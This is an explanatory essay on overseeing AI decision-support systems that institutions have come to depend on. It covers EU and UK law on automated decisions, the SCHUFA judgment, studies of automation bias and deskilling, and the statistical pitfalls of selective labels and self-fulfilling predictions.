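# Governing AI decision-support systems once institutions depend on them

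## Decision-support systems and what it means for an institution to depend on one

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person or body formally decides. Public bodies and companies use these systems to help decide which benefit claim to check, which patient to see first, which applicant to interview and what a minister should read before a meeting. Some apply a fixed formula. Others are machine-learning models, which extract patterns from past cases, and a growing number are large language models, which write text in reply to a request. After some years an institution may be unable to work easily without its system, and overseeing the system is then a different job from approving it at the start.

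In full automation, the output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. A camera system that sends out speeding fines by itself is fully automated, while one that shows an officer a photograph and a proposed fine to sign or reject supports a decision. An ordinary database returns what people have stored in it, by rules that anyone with access can check, so a clerk who asks for all claims above £10,000 gets exactly those. As the US think tank Brookings points out in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), administrators can trace an odd query result back to its source, whereas an AI system's reasoning for suggesting that someone be denied a benefit may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. Decision-support systems differ from databases in degree, since a database that lists claims by size is already ranking them, but their output depends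 more on designers' judgement about what counts as suspicious or urgent.

A risk score is the most familiar form. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning system combines administrative records into a score that helps child-welfare staff screen reports about families. A ranked feed does similar work for one person at a time: a social network predicts how each user will respond to each post and orders the posts accordingly, and the user chooses what to open. (Software that selects or orders items in this way is called a recommender system.) The newest form is the language model that drafts policy advice. Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants, researched topics and summarised documents, and had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, according to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*

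The Allegheny tool formally counts as decision support because staff make the decisions. But Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, counts it among systems that amount to delegated authority, because the designers' choice of objectives and data settles much of the outcome before any official looks at a case. How much power staff have in practice also depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own evidence contradicts it.

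### Dependence and where it comes from

An institution depends on a decision-support system when stopping or replacing it would cause more disruption or expense than the institution can readily bear. A simple test is to ask what would happen if the system were switched off next month. That leaves time to reassign people and find old forms, but not to run a tender or train a workforce. Suppose a benefits office uses a score to pick the claims that staff will check. The office depends on the score if, without it, nobody could say which claims to check, and payments stopped or went out unchecked. It doesn't if the clerks could go back to a checklist and lose a few hours a week. Many real cases probably fall between the two, with a backlog that lasts a few months.

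An institution can use a system heavily without depending on it. Redbox handled 30,000 messages a week, and by October 2025 the government was winding it down, in part because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. Officials evidently did not depend on Redbox, but they may have come to depend on having some chatbot, so the test for dependence has to specify whether one product is switched off or every tool of that kind. An institution can also depend on a system that saves it nothing, if it has dismantled the old way of working. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that promised productivity gains have not yet turned into substantial savings in government or in business.

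Dependence has five sources, and any one of them can be enough.

Contracts and data formats are the most visible sources of dependence. A city whose case files are stored in a supplier's own format must pay to convert them before it can try a rival product. The buyer often has few rights to begin with. *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (Hickok, 2022) notes that US federal purchasing rules exclude source code and algorithms from the "form, fit, function" data about a product. By Brookings' count, contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses of AI for which agencies gave details of development.

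Staff also lose skill. An insurer that has let a model grade its claims for six years may have nobody left who has graded one by hand. The National Audit Office says departments should plan for the risks of losing institutional knowledge and of harming how new recruits learn, since they used to start on the routine cases.

An institution also depends on a system when its managers have redesigned work around the output. A clinic that has based its rotas, appointment lengths and telephone scripts on the five bands of a triage score cannot remove the score without redesigning all three.

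An institution's records may exist only inside the system. A child-protection team that keeps its notes, past scores and reasons for overruling them in a supplier's application loses its records of open cases when the licence ends.

The last source of dependence is legal or political commitment to past outputs. A tax authority that has sent out thousands of demands based on a model's calculations can hardly call the model unsound without inviting every recipient to reopen their case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which *Designing transparency for government AI* cites as a warning, generated false debts against individuals, and the government had to defend or undo each one.

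Different sources of dependence need different remedies. An institution with enough money can get out of a contract within a year, but it cannot replace the judgement of people who have left that quickly. Many institutions also start from a weak position. Computing's *Legacy tech is blocking UK government's AI plans, says watchdog* summarises a 2025 parliamentary report, according to which about 28% of British government systems were "legacy", meaning end-of-life products that suppliers no longer support and nobody can update. Departments are now adding AI to old software they cannot stop using.

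### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost, and he called technologies that resist such remedies entrenched.

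His examples were nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, all of which are large, capital-intensive technologies with long lead times and special infrastructure. A provider of decision-support software, by contrast, can move a threshold in an afternoon. Such a system is hard to control mostly because of the contracts, habits, rotas and records that have grown up around it, so a technically trivial change can still be very hard for the institution.

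AI also weakens the dilemma's one consolation, that knowledge improves with time. Shen (2026) names rapid iteration and opacity among the features of AI that make the dilemma worse. Brookings adds that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. What an institution learned about last year's version may not hold for this year's, so the institution can end up with a system that it understands poorly and that is already hard to control.

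Oversight after adoption is therefore a separate problem. Before adoption, a reviewer can refuse a system with little disruption but has only test results and the supplier's claims to go on. Afterwards there is evidence from real use, but refusing the system would interrupt a service, perhaps for the people the reviewer wants to protect. Everyone involved knows this, so a threat to switch the system off loses much of its force. The institution that holds the evidence also has reasons to defend its choice. Collingridge called that attitude dogmatism and thought it flourished where scrutiny was light, secret or not fully independent.

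His advice was to keep alternatives open, to prefer decisions whose errors show up quickly and do little damage, and to continue monitoring entrenched technologies for as long as debate was possible. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained who counts as affected or how those people would gain influence. They also report a criticism that dividing early from late is too crude, because people work out what a technology is for while using it. This middle stage matters a good deal for decision support. Among the US federal uses for which agencies reported a stage in 2025, nearly 60% were still in pilot or earlier, when changing course is much easier.

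### The actors and two European laws

The provider is the organisation that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The affected person is the one whose claim, child or job application is at stake, and who, as Hickok observes of public services, can seldom opt out. A regulator enforces the law. An auditor examines a system against a stated criterion and reports the result to someone other than those who run it. A researcher studies it from outside, usually without any power to compel answers. One organisation can be both provider and deployer. US federal agencies built 28% of their deployed uses entirely in-house, according to the same partial data. Several organisations can also share a role. The consultancy Accenture helped develop Redbox as a layer around language models from other companies, and such an arrangement makes it hard to say who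 is responsible for a bad summary.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU regulation on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its duties increase with the role and size of the service. The strictest apply to very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the risks their services pose to society, act to reduce those risks and undergo independent audits (Articles 34, 35 and 37). They must also give non-public data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. The European Commission supervises these duties, and national regulators oversee most smaller services.

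The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers AI systems in general and sorts them by risk. It bans a few practices, requires openness about certain others, such as generating synthetic images, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for purposes listed in Annex III, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and have the system's conformity assessed. Deployers have separate duties. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk although it falls in a listed area, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European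 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the registration form and, because technical standards were late, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for products. A benefits office that adopted a scoring tool when the Act entered into force will have had more than three years to grow dependent on it before the duties apply.

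### How much use is on the public record

The fullest official counts come from the United States, where federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings found more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives White House budget office figures that show a 105% rise, from 1,757 to 3,611, across 56 agencies. The two sources agree on the 2025 total but differ on 2024, for which Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130 uses. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both greater use of AI and better reporting, as well as a jump in NASA's inventory.

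Agencies classed 445 of these uses as high-impact, and they left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but in 2025 the test narrowed to whether the output is "the principal basis" for it. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, agencies downgraded 32, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The same is true of many decision-support systems, because a person formally decides.

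The Dutch government introduced a public Algorithm Register after a scandal in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems in use or already tried at 70 government bodies, and found only 5% of them in the register. The register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, according to its own statistics, but these include algorithms that are not AI, so they cannot be used to update the 5% figure. When the register reached its first thousand entries, the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, in a statement that Privacy-Web reposted as *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. Some bodies may not know which algorithms they have. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding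 the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) describes the internal inventories of the ten largest municipalities as in poor shape.

Public bodies in Britain describe their tools in a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from November 2021. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 59 records had been published by May 2025, 53 of them in the preceding twelve months, so voluntary disclosure had produced about six in two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, and the government had met its promise to publish a record for every in-scope tool that it had identified in its departments by March 2025. But a legal duty alone does not guarantee useful records. Australian agencies have had to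 publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or contain little information.

Registers of tools are least informative about language models. The National Audit Office notes that ordinary office software now includes AI by default, and that other products run it in the background, where users don't always notice it. A department may therefore have a decision-support system without ever having bought one. Individual use is even harder to see. When AlgorithmWatch asked the German digital ministry about its minister's use of chatbots, the ministry said he had not used any in his official function, although he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with one.

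The American, Dutch, British and Australian schemes all concern public bodies, so a bank's credit model or a retailer's hiring tool appears in none of them. Companies are acquiring such tools much as government offices are. Santoro notes that Microsoft and Salesforce are building AI into the software that firms use to coordinate decisions across departments.

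## When a recommendation amounts to a decision

A benefits office that lets a computer refuse claims has legal duties that it may avoid if the computer only advises its clerks. In the EU, this difference comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. It must also tell people that it decides automatically and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let them ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

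None of this applies if a person took the decision. An organisation could therefore escape the duties by adding a clerk who approves every output, unless the law also considers what the clerk actually does. A tool that a company approved as support can also end up making the decisions in practice, without anyone intending it. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes how this happens when people defer to the tool's output, while its approval and its entry on the risk register stay unchanged. She offers no data on how often this happens.

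### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA sends lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

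The Court read Article 22 as requiring that there be a decision, that automated processing alone produce it, and that it have legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. On the effects, it relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". Where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, calculating the score is therefore itself a decision.

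Much of the Court's reasoning concerned a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. The Court did not let SCHUFA avoid this duty by describing the score as merely preparatory.

Under the judgment, the weight given to the output matters more than who signs the decision. The judgment's reach is less certain. The Court's concern about circumvention was tied to a three-party situation, so its reasoning does not exactly fit an office that calculates and uses its own score. The Court also set no percentage threshold. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, the Court relied on the referring court's account of how lenders use scores, so another case could depend on different evidence about practice.

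### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Court had called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. The Commission's version instead set out when automated decisions are allowed, and confirmed that they could be allowed even where a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this abandoned the general ban.

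The member states seem to have rejected the change. The Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists many changes to the GDPR in that position but none to Article 22, which suggests that the change was still left out. But negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree a position of their own, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law passes, the existing article and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

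### Other ways of drawing the line

The AI Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk purpose. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, which depends partly on a system "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One way to qualify is to perform only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. A program that sorts the documents in a claim might qualify. A score that predicts a claimant's behaviour would not, because the exemption excludes all systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Without that exclusion, providers could have argued that such scores are only preparatory, as SCHUFA did unsuccessfully.

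New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated tools audited for bias if the tools "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that says it weighs the score and the interview equally is not covered, and the employer initially makes that assessment itself.

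In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the word "solely" and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also loosened the rules, so organisations no longer need one of the GDPR's three grounds for most automated decisions that use no sensitive data, although they must still provide safeguards. European data protection authorities had interpreted human involvement similarly in their 2018 guidelines on the GDPR. They said that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

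Some legislators have avoided distinguishing recommendations from decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI law, before the state revised it in 2026, covered any AI output that helped in making an important decision and could alter the outcome. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A delivery company therefore cannot avoid that review by describing its system as support.

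### A caseworker with four minutes per file

Suppose a caseworker receives each benefit claim with a score and a recommendation to pay or refuse, both derived from the claimant's personal data. She may overrule the recommendation, but she has four minutes per file and must justify doing so in writing each time. She overrules it in 2% of files.

| Test | What settles the matter | Result for the caseworker's files |
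|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, wording alone | Whether automated processing alone produced the decision | Not solely automated, since she decides, unless her review is a token gesture |
| SCHUFA | Whether the score plays a determining role | Probably a decision, if low scores nearly always end in refusal |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system's purpose, and whether it profiles people | High-risk, however she uses it |
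| Local Law 144 | The weight of the output against other criteria | Outside the law, which covers only jobs; for job applications, it depends on the weights |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether her involvement is meaningful | Uncertain; the four minutes count against the office |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Whether the output could alter the outcome | Covered |
| Platform Work Directive | Whether a system took or supported the decision | Outside the law, which covers only platform work; a similar review there would be covered |

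The results differ because the laws have different purposes. The AI Act regulates products, and a provider has to classify its system before any caseworker uses it, so the classification cannot depend on how caseworkers behave. Article 22 of the GDPR protects a person against a particular decision, so the office's actual practice is relevant. A test based on practice is harder to evade by relabelling a decision as a recommendation, but it is also harder for a claimant to use, because the office holds the figures on how often staff depart from the score. The US federal "principal basis" test has the same weakness when agencies apply it to themselves.

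The caseworker's overall departure rate of 2% does not show how often a low score leads to refusal. Suppose the system recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 claims, and she departs from its recommendation in 20 of the 1,000. If all 20 are among the recommended refusals, she rejects one in five of them, and low scores lead to refusal in 80% of cases, which is not "almost all". If all 20 are among the 900 claims that the system would have paid, every low score leads to refusal. A court applying SCHUFA would therefore need the departure rate for unfavourable scores.

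The 2% also doesn't measure how well she reviews. If the system is wrong in 20 files and she changes exactly those, her review is perfect, but if it is wrong in 100, she misses at least 80 of the errors. Her working conditions are more informative. At four minutes per file she gets through 15 an hour, so if a written justification takes twelve minutes, each departure takes as long as reviewing three more files, while agreeing adds no time. An office has good reasons to want departures explained, since staff can be prejudiced or careless too. It could get much of the same benefit, with less pressure to agree, by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the files where she followed the score.

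### Sign-off as ratification

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains in general terms how such a caseworker, or a minister, can keep the right to decide while losing the ability to exercise it. Checking a polished draft takes far more effort than approving it, so whoever selects the evidence, prepares the options and writes the draft acquires most of the practical power. Niu draws the idea of the trap from the history of imperial China.

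The clearest parallel comes from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself, and then could not get through the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but rejecting one meant working through the matter again from the start, and the dynasty's official history records that he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Niu takes two further mechanisms from other dynasties. Under the Tang, the court eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to control which reports the emperor saw first, much as a search system now ranks the documents behind an AI summary. Under the Qin, a chancellor presented a deer at court, called it a horse and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Dissent in a modern office carries a milder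 penalty, but Niu thinks the incentive is similar, because an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong bears the full blame, while one who follows it can point to the tool's reliability.

The history illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how common it is today. Niu adds a statistical study of whether a public database recorded any AI incident in each of ten advanced democracies in each year from 2016 to 2024. Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their online public services had become more developed. The main estimate rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second model's estimate is significant, but that model could use only six of the countries. The outcome also measures publicity, which is far removed from the claim about sign-off. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out a more favourable explanation,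 that well-run digital administrations have fewer failures.

The argument is perhaps most useful for language models. When a caseworker uses a score, an office can count how often the caseworker departs from it. But an official who receives a drafted briefing may change ten sentences without changing which facts and options it includes, so frequent edits would not show that she had considered what the draft omitted. Niu's proposed signs of trouble suit this case better: whether anyone can trace the evidence behind a draft, how many options remain when it reaches the person who signs it, and what happens when that person asks for verification.

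### The Avola register entry

Public records rarely contain the facts needed to tell whether staff review a tool's recommendations or simply approve them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how a Dutch city's algorithm register describes Avola, a tool that caseworkers use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from past cases. The AI Act may not cover it, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The researchers worked with eight people: four municipal staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. They used a method from safety engineering in which analysts name the losses to prevent, map who controls what, and look for ways the controls could fail.

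According to the register, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make their decisions. The participant suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they disagreed with Avola. This was one participant's conjecture, and the study did not measure working conditions or how often caseworkers overrule the tool.

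The city let the researchers read its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which the register mentions but does not reproduce. They learned from it that nobody tracked error metrics. When asked about errors, the city had said they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The assessment mentioned legal tests before deployment but did not describe them. A citizen's complaint about a decision goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. De Troya and colleagues warn that a systematic error could persist if staff do not analyse complaints together.

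One of their scenarios shows how the safeguard could fail even when the tool applies the law correctly. A government database holds outdated information about a claimant, Avola applies the right rule to the wrong facts, and the caseworker accepts the result because she believes the tool "simply implements the law". The researchers found no evidence of an actual violation of rights, but the city could not have shown from its own records that caseworkers catch such errors.

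### What experiments have found about reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on human review. Green compared 41 policies that prescribe such oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and by letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

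Automation bias is the main psychological reason for his pessimism. Experiments in the 1990s found that people follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and later reviews found that operators check a reliable system less because they have other things to attend to. Checking less is often sensible, since a clerk who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row would waste a lot of time by checking the next one from scratch. But if she doesn't check, she will probably miss an error when one occurs.

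A randomised trial from 2025 suggests that doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. Half the doctors received correct recommendations, while for the others the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The doctors who saw the errors scored about 73% on average, against 85% in the other group. This gap overstates the harm of bad advice because the comparison group had good advice. A third group with no advice would have shown how many diagnoses the errors spoiled.

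Officials do not always defer more to algorithms than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, that compared how far people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them wary. The comparison also does not show whether they followed bad advice too readily from both sources.

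The most encouraging evidence comes from real work with the Allegheny child-welfare tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. Green's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that reviewers cannot catch errors, though it is more defensible as a criticism of agencies that assume they will.

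### Loss of skill

A reviewer can correct a system only while she still knows how to do the work herself. The best-known recent evidence that this ability can decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to highlight suspicious areas on the screen.

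Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the task.

The study was observational, and something other than AI, such as the mix of patients or the workload, may have changed between the two periods. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were paying less attention when the highlights were missing, a lapse they might recover from quickly. Searching a moving image is unlike reading a benefit claim, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much caseworkers' performance would change. Even so, an institution that names human review as its safeguard should check whether its reviewers can still do the task unaided, and the colonoscopy result suggests that these checks may need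 to start within months of adoption.

### Conditions for useful review

Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from badly organized review. They argue that people will catch errors that software cannot if they have enough time, have information from outside the system, and face no penalty for disagreeing with it. Researchers have tested each of these conditions to some extent, though mostly outside public administration.

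The evidence on whether time pressure worsens reliance on AI advice is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Giving the caseworker more time per file may therefore help less than one would hope, particularly if she has nothing else to consult.

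Independent judgement has a clearer effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Asking the caseworker to decide before she sees the score would make her review more independent, but she would also reject more good recommendations, and the office would lose much of the time it had hoped to save. The Allegheny result suggests that independent information is more valuable, since workers there could compare the score with facts about the family. But it can't show how much that information mattered, because nobody varied what the workers could see.

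*Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck and colleagues, directly tested how the effort of disagreeing affects people's judgments. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to correct it. The extra work made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This is the closest parallel to requiring the caseworker to justify departures in writing, and it suggests that the requirement suppresses some departures she ought to make. But disagreeing took participants only a little effort, while an official who disagrees with a system may also fear a supervisor or a public inquiry.

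None of these experiments varied all three conditions together, and none followed officials who had worked with the same system for years. An institution can run two simpler tests itself. It can add files with known errors to the normal workload and count how many the caseworker catches, and it can have a colleague decide a sample of ordinary files without seeing the score. Both tests work fairly well for benefit claims, where the law and the documents usually determine the right answer. They are much harder to run on a score that predicts harm to a child, because the office may not learn whether the prediction was right until after it has intervened to prevent the harm.

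## Measuring a system that changes the outcomes it is judged by

Institutions usually judge a system by comparing its outputs with what happened afterwards. Before adoption this is fairly simple, because the supplier can score old cases whose outcomes are on file. Once staff act on the scores, two problems arise. The institution may learn outcomes only for the cases it acted on, a problem known as selective labels (a label is the recorded outcome of a case). Acting on a forecast may also change what happens, which makes the forecast a performative prediction.

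### Errors that nobody looked for

Bail is the standard example of selective labels. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if she releases him, so the records can't show whether the people she detained would have reoffended. Child-protection hotlines have the same problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the outcome of a report becomes known only if someone screens it in.

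Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims. Its score flags 1,000, and staff check all of these and find errors in 200. The office now knows that one flag in five is right. It doesn't know the detection rate, the share of all errors that the score catches, because nobody has checked the other 9,000 claims. The rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if all of those claims contain errors (200 of 9,200), to 100%, if none do.

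Now suppose staff also check 600 randomly chosen unflagged claims and find 20 errors. That rate of 3.3% implies about 300 errors among the 9,000 unflagged claims and 500 in all, so the score catches about 40% of errors. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors. The usual 95% interval runs from 171 to 429 missed errors, which puts the detection rate between 32% and 54%. (Wilson's formula, which behaves better when errors are rare, gives 30% to 51%.) Halving the width of the interval would take about 2,400 checks instead of 600. The rough estimate is still useful. Flagged claims are six times as likely as unflagged ones to contain an error, so the score is much better than chance, but it probably misses more than half of the errors.

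These checks find one error for every 30 claims, compared with one in five among the flagged claims, and 580 people have to answer questions about claims that were correct. The office can reduce this burden by checking a larger share of the claims just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, as long as it selects claims at random within each group and weights the results to account for the different shares.

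*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists the usual substitutes for such checks, including filling in the missing outcomes from the observed ones and using another outcome as a proxy. Many statistical methods assume that the recorded data contain everything that influenced which cases staff acted on. That is often false. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a judge may know things about a defendant that the algorithm's data leave out. In the benefits office, caseworkers who check unflagged claims because something looks odd will find more errors than if they chose claims at random, so projecting their results onto all 9,000 claims would exaggerate the number missed.

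Retraining does not close the gap, because a model trained only on checked claims gets no information about the kinds of claim it never flags. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme case in which every model within a certain range accepts only one type of applicant, and all applicants of that type have the same outcome. The institution learns nothing about the other applicants, however often it retrains on the ones it accepted.

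### Alarms that prevent what they predict

When staff prevent the outcomes a system predicts, the records of flagged cases become misleading, and a random sample of unflagged cases cannot correct this. Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 80 would deteriorate without extra attention. Staff respond and prevent 60 of these cases. The records show that 20 flagged patients deteriorated, so an alarm that was right 80% of the time appears right only 20% of the time. If staff had prevented all 80 cases, the alarm would appear to be always wrong. A manager relying on these records might switch the alarm off. An engineer might retrain the model on them, and the new version would rate such patients as low-risk.

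The apparent detection rate falls as well. If another 20 patients deteriorate without any alarm, the true rate is 80 of 100, but the records show 20 of 40.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured the size of this distortion in simulations where the model itself never got worse. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent detection rate was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the apparent share of correct alarms was about 65% too low. The apparent share of unflagged patients who remain well stayed accurate, but only if the model influences staff through its alerts alone.

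### Forecasts that make themselves true

The reverse case is more dangerous, because the harm makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and then treats only the patients with the better forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse forecast, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these were the patients the treatment was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

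An invented example shows why routine monitoring would miss this. There are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment, while 40 of those with fast tumours survive if treated and only 20 if not. Because of the model, the patients with fast tumours go untreated, and 20 more of them die within six months. Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

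A rising AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on whom the hospital treated before it adopted the model. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a rise is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good forecasts. If it used to treat nobody and now treats those at high risk, a fall is a sign of benefit. Calibration is no more reliable. A model is well calibrated if, among patients whose predicted risk is 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after adoption has changed no outcomes, either because the same patients are treated as before or because the changes in treatment make no difference.

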